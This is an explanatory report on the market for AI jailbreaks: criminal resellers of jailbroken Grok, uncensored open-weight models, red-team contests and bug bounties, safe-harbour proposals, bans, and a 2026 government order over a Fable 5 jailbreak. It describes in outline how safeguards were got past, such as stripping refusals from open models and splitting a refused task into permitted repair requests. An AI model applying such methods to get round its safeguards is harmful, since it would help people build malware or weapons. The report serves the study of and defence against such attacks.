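The sellers told a cybercrime network that Kriminal was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API", meaning that it did not rely on someone else's model reached over the internet. ThreatDown examined the code that the website sent to visitors' browsers and found a list of suppliers. The code listed Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for most tasks and Anthropic's Claude for long documents. The chatbot also named Grok when the researchers asked what it was, though its operators could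 have made it give any answer. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) cautions that nothing else supports the link to Claude, and that the code does not show how Kriminal got access to it.

Kriminal claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If both figures are true, users sent about eight messages each, and at ten cents per message the total cost would have been about $1,840. Revenue would have been higher if subscribers paid for messages they never sent. Still, the users look more like curious visitors than a large criminal clientele.

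Reselling Grok's answers broke xAI's rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026), but by 19 August neither company had said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts behind the service. ThreatDown thinks Kriminal would be hard to shut down because each supplier sees only its own part of the business. The payment firm, for example, sees a payment but not what the customer bought. xAI could do more than the other suppliers because it could read the requests and close the account, but the operators could then have opened another account or switched to a different model.

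Luciferus appeared on Exploit five days after ThreatDown published its findings. Its seller offered it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude, at $35, $55 or $75 a month. The service's website listed plans with different names and lower prices, from $22 to about $47, and Sophos could not explain the difference. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that Sophos could not verify the claim that Luciferus ran on its own model with 120 billion parameters (weights). The researchers thought, with low confidence, that it was built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They asked the cheapest version for simple malware and got some code, but did not test it.

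If Sophos is right about Qwen, Luciferus has an advantage over Kriminal. An update to Grok could break Kriminal's jailbreak, while nobody outside Luciferus can change the model it runs. But not all sellers are moving to open models. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* found that the market had settled on jailbroken commercial models by the end of 2025. Kriminal was still selling them the following summer.

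### Where hobbyists and criminals meet

Methods seem to pass mainly from hobbyists to criminals. When Sophos studied criminal forums in 2023, it found members discussing jailbreaks that were already public elsewhere, and little evidence that they had invented new ones. Some have since claimed discoveries of their own. On 10 June 2026 a Russian-speaking member of ReHub, another hacking forum, claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions within a day of its release. The post offered a demonstration, the complete file and an explanation for free. Pliny announces jailbreaks in much the same way. ZeroFox admits it cannot always verify its information, so the ReHub member's claim may be false.

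The two groups also share tools. On one cybercrime forum, a user wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended a free program that hobbyists use to alter open-weight models, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a National Public Radio report. The models and the programs are on Hugging Face and GitHub, the ordinary websites where developers share AI models and code, although a US congressman said after a demonstration of altered models in April that such software was available on "kind of the black market".

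Legitimate businesses use the same websites. Venice, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored model from a developer who had started as a hobbyist. Volunteers then made 73 repackaged copies of it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 77 projects on GitHub that used either this model or Venice's service, including at least one imitation of WormGPT. One of the three busiest repackagers of altered models is a student, and altered models make up a small part of the student's collection of more than 26,000 models.

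Criminals and hobbyists use many of the same online spaces and tools. Nobody has counted the people who belong to both groups, and pseudonyms would make counting them very difficult. A criminal can download a hobbyist's file without ever speaking to the person who made it.

### Counting the altered models

Account bans and patches do not affect an open-weight model running on someone's own computer. Removing the trained refusals from such a model used to take expertise, but since late 2025 free software has automated most of the process. Many users do not need the software, because they can download a model that someone else has altered. 10a Labs, a security research company, counted 3,471 altered models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The average number published each month rose from about 89 before the best-known program appeared to about 338 afterwards.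 Other people had repackaged these models into 8,164 compressed copies, most of them suited to ordinary computers. The totals are approximate because an AI model sorted the search results and nobody checked the sorting for errors.

ThreatDown used a simpler method in July 2026 and found 6,644 models whose publishers had labelled them "uncensored" or something similar. But the label doesn't guarantee that a model will comply with every unsafe request. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), which 10a Labs cites, reports tests in which altered models complied with about 74% of unsafe requests. It also found that the top 5% of providers accounted for more than 60% of downloads, so most altered models probably have few users.

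The models that ThreatDown found had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. Downloads don't show how many people have the models, because an automated system may fetch the same file repeatedly and copies passed on privately are not counted. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, lists 11,598 models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, which implies a far larger all-time total of about 179 million. But the most downloaded model on its list, with 20 million downloads, is an unaltered release by the French company Mistral, so the study is a poor guide to altered models alone.

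What people do with these models on their own computers is mostly hidden from outsiders. National Public Radio found only anecdotes, such as X users who said they made pornography and a member of a pro-Islamic State chat room who claimed to have researched explosives. 10a Labs looked at 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. More than a third were general chatbots, and only nine were dedicated malware generators. It classed 25% of the total as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. But its definition of malicious covered content that exploits the lack of safeguards as well as hacking and fraud, and again an AI model alone did the sorting.

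### How long a jailbreak stays valuable

A criminal has less reason to jailbreak a closed model if a downloaded one is just as good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Developers of closed models may have had equally good private models earlier, so open models could be further behind their best work.

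Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, estimated the gap at six to seven months. The best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Earlier in the year, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests and models, so Epoch's higher figure does not show that the gap had grown again.

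A jailbreak of the best closed model therefore gives an attacker a few months' lead over people who use open ones. After that, an open model will probably do the same work. Anthropic's draft scale grades a jailbreak by what it adds to existing tools, so the same jailbreak would deserve a lower grade as better open models came out.

Uren (2026) argued in a Lawfare security newsletter that progress in open models had made the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos models moot. That goes too far, because defenders can fix many flaws in six months. After the makers of the Firefox browser tried an early version of Mythos on their code, they released 423 bug fixes in April 2026, compared with 31 in April 2025. An open model that later reaches the same level will find fewer flaws in updated copies of Firefox.

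The leading open models are too large for a laptop, so a criminal who wants to use one usually has to rent powerful computers, whose owner can cut off access. In 10a Labs' collection, 41% of the models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. ReliaQuest, another security company, found that most forum users considered abusing an existing model far more realistic than building their own. Early in 2026, according to ThreatDown, an attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations, but an attempt to reach a water utility's controls failed.

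Some open models may not need a jailbreak, at least for some hacking and biology tasks. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Duties for developers and hosts

Supporters of tamper resistance want developers to build safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Filtering the training data is the most promising method so far, but it is harder for hacking than for biological weapons, because the same skill at finding flaws can be used to repair software or to attack it. Developers could at least try to remove the safeguards from their own models before release and publish the test results. This would not strengthen the safeguards, but it would show the public how much protection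 they gave.

Others want to impose duties on hosts such as Hugging Face. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found significant gaps in how the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice deal with the cyber risks of open models. A host could refuse models that their makers trained for harmful purposes, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. Such a rule might have most effect on compressed copies, because 10a Labs found that three accounts had published 52% of them, whereas more than 1,000 people or groups had altered models. Hugging Face no longer carries the profile or models of one of those accounts, which had published 936 copies. But 10a Labs says that further copies remain elsewhere, and restricting the other two accounts would also affect people who use them for harmless models.

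Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for altering models, rejects the case for restrictions. He told National Public Radio that AI models are tools for finding and processing information, much like search engines, and that criminals will use them as they use other tools. He also objects to a few companies deciding what everyone else may ask, and argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He is already working to keep his program available in case hosts remove altered models, so a ban could push the activity elsewhere.

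Altered models have legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, mentioned cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher, said police might use them to simulate attacks. But Hunter also described altered models that cheerfully encouraged a user to build a bomb, which no search engine does. A model that can write and run an attack by itself differs even more from a search engine.

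Some supporters of open models have had doubts. A run of serious software flaws became public in October 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He added that the heavy load on emergency responders looked like a sign that the system was working. The episode concerned AI in general, so it is weak evidence for restricting open models.

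Weidmann's argument about power is harder to answer than his comparison with search engines. Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos 5, and an independent researcher or a small charity had little chance of being chosen. Wider access for people who can show good intentions would partly answer this objection, but the company would still decide who qualified.

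## Companies that pay and recruit jailbreakers, 2023 to 2026

AI companies also pay for jailbreaks, and by July 2026 OpenAI was offering $50,000 for one. They took the idea from software companies, which have paid outsiders to report flaws since the 1990s. The arrangement suits jailbreaks less well than bugs, because a programmer can usually fix a bug for good, while a blocked jailbreak may work again after small changes.

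### The DEF CON event of August 2023

AI Village runs the AI security programme at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. In 2022 it began planning a contest in which visitors would attack AI models with the developers' consent. The plan nearly failed, according to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*. A few companies were interested until ChatGPT came out that November and people began posting its worst answers. The organisers promised to report every flaw privately. Their friends inside the companies believed them, but the lawyers and communications staff did not, and by the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel.

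Austin Carson, whose organisation SeedAI campaigns for wider access to AI, rescued the plan by arranging a trial with college students at a Texas festival in March 2023. The White House science office's support for the idea helped persuade the companies' senior managers. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

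Participants chose from the contest's 20 challenges, which varied in difficulty. According to CyberScoop, they tried to make the models reveal stored credit card numbers, spread political misinformation or claim to be sentient. The organisers hid the models' names and agreed to wait six months before publishing any flaws. They supplied locked-down laptops so that nobody would be tempted to publish sooner. They left out image generators because disturbing pictures upset people more than text does, and they had a therapist on call, though nobody asked for one.

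Over three days, 2,244 people took part. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* counts 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages, and says that SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states. In 15 of the 20 challenges, successful conversations were shorter than unsuccessful ones, so success usually didn't come from persisting with one line of attack. The crowded conference network disrupted logins, and the hurried fix put users' passwords into web addresses and from there into the organisers' logs, which they then had to clean.

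These figures measure activity and don't show whether companies fixed the flaws. Companies told KQED that they would use the data to make their systems safer and publish some of it, but because the models were anonymous, visitors could not tell which company's model had done badly. The clearest gain was trust, since companies that had refused to deal with hackers in January sat beside them in August. The 2024 event was less of a show. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) explains that participants worked on a single model and practised writing proper flaw reports, which are more useful to a developer than a collection of strange answers.

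### Anthropic's challenge of February 2025

Anthropic twice asked outsiders to attack its classifiers. In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months trying to break a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which in this test meant a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power, so it might not have been practical in a product.

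The company then built a lighter version. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the guarded one. Refusals in ordinary conversations rose by only 0.38 percentage points, although running the model took about 24% more computing power.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to break a model guarded by Anthropic's classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. All 339 passed the first level, so the count probably leaves out people who failed it.

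At first entrants competed without prize money. On the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two. The prize money may have drawn more effort, or the entrants may have needed the week. Anthropic judged one of the four methods universal and another borderline. It paid both prizes and added awards for the other two entrants, which brought the total to $55,000.

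The conditions favoured the attackers. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real poisoner would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

Anthropic promised to use the results in later versions but did not name a specific fix, so it is hard to tell what the contest changed. The company kept the same general approach, and Fable 5 also went on sale protected by classifiers. The contest may have helped that model resist outside testers, but so may the company's other work in the intervening sixteen months.

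### What one serious flaw cost

The February challenge is one of the few cases with enough published figures to calculate what a company paid per serious flaw. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total. That is $13,750 per flaw if each of the four complete passes counts, $55,000 if only the universal jailbreak counts, and $27,500 if the borderline case is counted with it.

Participants put in about 925 hours for each complete pass. The prize money averaged roughly $15 per hour of participants' time, though four entrants received all of it. Hiring testers for the same 3,700 hours at $100 an hour would have cost $370,000. Professionals might have needed fewer hours, and the prize money doesn't include the cost of Anthropic's staff or the computing for 300,000 chats. The contest was still cheap for a week of attacks by hundreds of motivated people.

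The Department of Defense paid about $1,090 for each valid flaw in Hack the Pentagon, including the contractor's fee. That price is hard to compare with Anthropic's, because many of the Pentagon's flaws were probably common website faults, while Anthropic was paying for a way through defences it had built specifically to stop jailbreaks.

### OpenAI's private bounties

OpenAI chose a closed format for biology. In July 2025, its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several prompts. Applicants gave their affiliation and track record, and OpenAI also invited people from its list of trusted biology testers. A non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

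OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes that autumn. The following April, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize at $25,000 but cut the questions to five. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI made the scheme permanent and raised the reward to $50,000, according to its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). The announcement named no previous winner. The higher reward may mean that universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, or that $25,000 had not attracted enough skilled people.

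Applicants must already have a ChatGPT account, which seems to exclude anyone whose account OpenAI has closed. The rules also favour people with credentials. That preference is easier to defend for biology than for most subjects, because a successful entry contains the dangerous answers as well as the method for getting them.

### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan, a security start-up, runs contests for several AI companies at once through a website called the Arena. In October 2025, it reported 6,600 members and $350,000 in rewards. By 2026, about 15,000 people were using the site, according to Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude*, though far fewer take part in any one contest.

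The best documented contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a partner. Participants tried to make AI agents (models that can act through other software) break their instructions. Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming* reports nearly 2,000 participants, 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 successes and $171,000 in prizes. Gray Swan (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would help judge the entries, so both governments could see the attacks at first hand.

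That works out to $2.76 per success, but a success here is a much smaller achievement than a universal jailbreak. One participant could use similar wording against many of the 22 models and be credited with a success each time. Participants earned about $86 each on average.

The rules rewarded more than the number of successful attacks. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* set aside $10,000 for people who found harmless requests that the models wrongly refused, which gave developers evidence against making their safeguards too strict. Another $5,000 went to newcomers, at $100 each for the first 50 to break a model.

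Finding weaknesses proved much easier than removing them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* turned the contest's attacks into a standard test, and the attacks achieved nearly every goal in it against every agent tested. A year later, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models in another contest, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported in March 2026 that no model had "come out clean". Other companies have copied the format. In August 2026, *Agents of Chaos*, from the security firm CrowdStrike, announced a $100,000 contest open to "anyone who can type".

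### From the forum to the payroll

Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, started jailbreaking because he found it funny to watch a model fail. In nearly a year he entered more than 1,000 of the Arena's challenges and earned $10,000, less than $10 per challenge. He told Forbes that he had come to see the testing as important. He already had a good job, which made the low pay easier to accept.

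The contests give people who want such a job a public record of their skill. The ten participants with the most successes in the 2025 contest could skip ahead to interviews at Gray Swan or the UK AI Security Institute. Gray Swan also advertises *Proving Ground*, its series of weekly challenges, as a way to build a track record "that gets you hired". An interview doesn't guarantee a job, but these routes are still far more direct than Joe Engressia's plan to get hired by getting arrested.

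Some jailbreakers work on contract. John V told Latent Space that he and Pliny had shared research and done "some contracts" together before they became friends. OpenAI banned Pliny's account, reversed the ban and later gave Pliny a short period of contract work. Pliny's skill at jailbreaking led to both the ban and the contract, so the company evidently had no settled view of whether Pliny was a threat or a resource.

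Specialist firms do much of the remaining testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired Irregular, a start-up that tests how people might use models for cyberattacks or fraud, according to The Information. Such firms can sign contracts and keep secrets, which an informal network can't. It is unknown how many of their staff learned jailbreaking on forums, and people who got hired are easier to find than those who tried and failed.

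### Secrecy, pay and the wrong participants

Many jailbreakers object most to the secrecy. Pliny got about four levels into Anthropic's challenge before hitting a fault in the website, then called on the company to publish the attacks it had collected. Pliny thought that volunteers had produced the data and everyone working on AI security should be able to learn from it. Anthropic published the participation figures, the winners' names and a summary of the kinds of method that worked, but not the full collection.

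A company can argue that publishing working attacks on chemical-weapons safeguards would help people who want to use such weapons. As with ordinary software bugs, that risk is a better reason to delay publication, for example by the DEF CON organisers' six months, than to ban it permanently. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement gives no date after which people who find jailbreaks may publish them.

Secrecy also keeps other developers from learning about flaws that may affect their models. Longpre and Appel (2025) point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one model often exists in similar ones, yet researchers who report it at all may tell only one company. A researcher who has signed one company's agreement may be unable to warn the others.

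At least 335 of the 339 people in Anthropic's challenge got no money, although their failed attempts gave the company useful evidence that its classifiers worked. Anthropic paid nearly twice what it had offered, and many people would have taken part for fun, as the first two days showed. But companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford to pay for serious work even when it fails, and those that don't will hear mostly from people who have another income.

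Bounties may also reach the wrong people. Someone planning a mass poisoning is unlikely to apply to OpenAI and list their past work, so most of the money goes to people who would never have done any harm. Prizes for newcomers also attract people who weren't already jailbreaking, and they keep what they learn. Pliny told Latent Space that an experienced attacker will simply switch to another model.

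The companies' best answer is that they are buying information, regardless of the seller's character. If a report leads to a repair, the repair also stops people who would have used the method for harm. But a bounty that produces no repair only pays people to practise. An attacker who switches to a weaker model loses some capability, at least for the months it takes open models to catch up.

### The case for a safe harbour

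Contests protect only the people a company has admitted, and only for the tasks it has set. Someone who finds a flaw through ordinary use of the product has usually broken the terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney gave no warning or refunds when it repeatedly banned an artist who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted pictures.

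The 23 researchers asked companies for two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith, since it could otherwise withdraw the promise from anyone who embarrassed it. A technical safe harbour would protect the same people from losing their accounts, because without access they could not continue testing even if they were safe from lawsuits.

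Because a malicious user can also claim to be doing research, the proposal bases protection on conduct. Anyone who ignores the reporting rules or breaks the law gets none, so a criminal would gain nothing by pretending. This works for lawsuits, which come after the event, but companies close accounts while the activity is still going on and its purpose may be unclear. The researchers therefore suggest that universities or non-profit organisations approve testers in advance and answer for any misuse. Alternatively, a company could let suspended researchers appeal, and it could explain its decisions and, ideally, have outsiders review them.

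Advance approval suits a graduate student better than a hobbyist with a pseudonym and no institution. Amateurs could more easily use an appeal, since they could point to what they had done and reported. Under either system, a company could leave a tester's account open while its classifiers kept blocking dangerous answers. Keeping those safeguards on matters most in biology, where a single complete answer may do harm whatever the tester intended.

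A company that offers a safe harbour still cannot excuse a crime, and some tests of image generators could produce pictures that are illegal to make for any reason. Longpre and colleagues want governments to deal with those cases.

The 2025 proposal added a reporting system. People who find flaws would fill in a standard form with the model's name, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, and an estimate of how often it occurs. A central office would pass each report to every company affected and decide how long to wait before telling the public. Longpre and Appel also want companies to accept anonymous reports, which would suit jailbreakers who keep their names private, and to pay for safety flaws as well as conventional security bugs. The office would need excellent security because it would hold unrepaired jailbreaks.

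### The copyright ruling of 2024

Researchers also asked the US government for an exemption from the ban on breaking digital locks, which had once put people who jailbroke their phones at legal risk. The Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024 on the advice of Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office.

The refusal was only a limited defeat, because *2024 Section 1201 Register's Recommendation* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024) concludes that the legal ban on breaking digital locks probably does not cover jailbreak prompts. In law, a digital lock must require something, such as a password, before it gives access to a copyrighted work. An AI model's safeguards have no such requirement, because an almost endless variety of prompts gets through them, and the model processes a jailbreak prompt like any other text. The recommendation takes a similar view of people who open a new account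 after their old one is banned. They log in with a valid password, and most courts have not treated that as breaking a lock.

She also thought an exemption would solve the wrong problem, because the obstacle for researchers was the companies' control over their own systems. A company could still close an account after any change to copyright law. She cited Longpre and colleagues' own paper on this point. She thought an exemption might also do harm by implying that anyone outside its terms was breaking the law.

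Another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, supported the exemption. It agreed with most of her reasoning but thought that using a jailbreak prompt to extract a model's hidden instructions could count as breaking a digital lock, a question courts may have to decide.

Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told reporters that the refusal to grant an exemption for AI security research was "not a statement by us" on the merits of the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). In the final rule, the Librarian agreed that the subject deserved attention from Congress and regulators (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). Supporters of the request called the outcome a partial victory in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright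 Office*, but warned that other methods might still violate copyright law and that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act remained a risk. The Justice Department's 2022 policy only partly reduces that risk, because it protects security research, and testing for racist or false answers may not qualify.

### Which companies promise protection

Longpre and colleagues compared seven AI companies in early 2024 and gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere partial credit for promising researchers legal protection. Google, Inflection and Midjourney got no credit, although Google ran a bug bounty. Most of the promises covered conventional security flaws, such as ways into other people's accounts, and left out jailbreaks. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide who had acted in good faith.

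OpenAI went furthest. After reading a draft of the paper, it extended its promise to cover research on model vulnerabilities and "academic model safety research". The scope remained unclear, and a hobbyist might not count as an academic. A year later, Longpre and Appel still said that independent testing of AI lacked legal protection.

Since then companies have opened more official programmes for jailbreakers, including one for reporting jailbreaks that Anthropic started in June 2026. An amateur who joins one gets clearer permission than the general terms of service offer, but only for the models and questions the company has chosen.

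## Bans, prosecutions and the withdrawal of Fable 5, 2024 to 2026

The companies that pay for jailbreaks also punish people for them, usually with a small penalty such as a warning or a closed account. A few people who sold jailbroken access or made malware with a chatbot's help have been taken to court. The harshest measure so far was a US government order in June 2026, which targeted an AI model and cut off access for all its users.

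### Account bans

A company can close an account in minutes without needing permission. Anyone who tests a hosted model for forbidden answers risks losing their account, even if they plan to report what they find, because the testing itself breaks the usage policy.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems step by step but showed users only a summary of its reasoning. People immediately tried to make it reveal the rest, and OpenAI emailed some of them to warn that they could lose access. A few said they had only mentioned the model's reasoning. Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bug bounties for generative AI, complained that his warning got in the way of safety research. OpenAI had said it hid the reasoning partly for competitive advantage, so the warnings protected a trade secret as well as the public.

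Wrongful bans do the most damage to people who use their own names and pay for their accounts, like the artist whom Midjourney banned repeatedly without a refund. Someone with a pseudonym and a spare email address can open a new account the same day.

By 2026 companies could often block a request without closing the account. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes asking Fable 5 to find recent research on jailbreaks and having a classifier mistakenly pass the conversation to a weaker model. The only harm was a worse answer. A company that relies on classifiers can therefore tolerate more mistakes than one that closes accounts.

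### Reddit and X

In December 2025 Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with more than 229,000 members. The technology news site PiunikaWeb reported that members had no warning. Visitors found a notice that the forum had broken Rule 8, which forbids interfering with the normal use of Reddit, with no further explanation. The rule doesn't obviously apply to a forum about other companies' products. Some people guessed that the prompts shared there might have affected Reddit's deals to supply data to AI companies, but nobody outside Reddit seems to know why it closed the forum.

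Few of the 229,000 could have been active jailbreakers, since even people who post jailbreaks seldom post more than one. The forum was more useful as a place for newcomers to look up what had worked.

When the Reddit forum closed, members moved to Discord servers, and some put their prompts on decentralised platforms, where no single owner can delete them. Nobody counted how many people moved. Casual readers were probably less likely to move than the people who wrote the prompts, so the closure may have reduced the number of users more than the number of new methods. AI companies also lost an easy way to see those methods. Their staff could read the Reddit forum as easily as any member could, but a Discord server may be hard to find, and a method they don't see there has more time to work.

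X's new terms of service, in effect from 15 January 2026, forbid "jailbreaking", as well as "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" intended to override safety controls. Anyone who breaks them can lose their account. Pliny was among the first to notice the change. Prompt engineering usually just means wording a request carefully, so whether it breaks the rules depends largely on how X judges the user's intention. The same terms let X train Grok on people's prompts, so the company had its own model to protect.

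PiunikaWeb reported that GitHub was also removing jailbreak collections and saw signs of a coordinated effort by the big platforms, but its only evidence of coordination was the timing. In 2026, after these measures, Open Measures still saw jailbreakers advertising on X, and 10a Labs found many GitHub projects built around uncensored models.

### Lawsuits and convictions

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. According to the complaint, they had collected access keys stolen from Microsoft's customers and used them to reach OpenAI's image generator on Microsoft's servers. They then bypassed the safeguards and sold access to others, with instructions. Buyers, it said, made harmful pictures, including sexual images of celebrities.

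The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Members began blaming one another online, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

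The seizure disrupted one business, but an American civil judgment is hard to enforce in Iran or Vietnam, and other sellers remained. Kriminal was offering jailbroken access to Grok about 18 months later.

The stolen keys made Microsoft's case much easier. Microsoft relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, copyright law and other statutes, and with the keys it could prove unauthorised access without showing that jailbreaking was illegal. Showing that would have been difficult, because the Copyright Office had concluded two months earlier that a jailbreak prompt probably does not break a digital lock.

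A criminal case in Japan also left the question open. Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old with no professional background in computing, got code for a virus from free chatbots by hiding his purpose. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years. Police had found no damage from the virus. Japanese law bans making a virus without good reason, so prosecutors did not need to show that he had used it or that misleading a chatbot was a crime. Neither case suggests much legal risk for a hobbyist who tricks a model into writing something harmless, such as a rude poem.

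### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Within days, Amazon alerted the US government that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, points out that Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) also mentions researchers at several other companies. The strongest official response to any jailbreak therefore followed a discovery by corporate researchers, with no amateurs involved.

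Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs a security company, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. Willison, a programmer who followed the affair on his blog, quotes her account. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris thought the model had worked as intended, since defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. She said Anthropic was not paying her, though the company chose whom to consult.

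The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison lost access at 9:59 that evening, according to a script he had testing it once a minute. The government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model, according to CNAS. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to consider whether they also needed ways to check users' nationality.

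The government feared that hostile actors could get past the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Officials said the warning had come from a "highly credible trusted partner". They seem to have tried persuasion first. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. CNAS writes that the government issued the order when the company did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

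Anthropic thought the evidence was too weak to justify that. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It argues that applying this standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases of advanced models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with published reasons and technical evidence.

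### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main defence was that other models could have given the Amazon researchers the same help as Fable 5. When it tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 on the same material, all three found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic did not mention in its statement of 12 June. All eight models that Anthropic tried could write an equivalent demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

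Craig Neidorf's lawyer won with much the same argument in 1990, when he produced two cheap pamphlets that contained more information about the 911 system than *Phrack* had printed. The comparison supports Anthropic on the question of harm, because nobody needed to jailbreak Fable 5 to get what the Amazon researchers got.

It does not fully answer the government, which had reason to worry about what else the same method might unlock, even if it had so far unlocked little of importance. Anthropic's reply depends on how it builds its classifiers. The company sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that anything dangerous lies well inside the blocked area. It calls the outer part of that area a safety margin, and says the Amazon technique got into the margin but no further.

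An outsider could not have checked that claim on 12 June. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested the safeguards from before and after the episode. They found both "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic, the company whose safeguards they were judging. If that report is accurate, the order interrupted a service for hundreds of millions of people over a weakness that tests could have shown to be less serious than it seemed.

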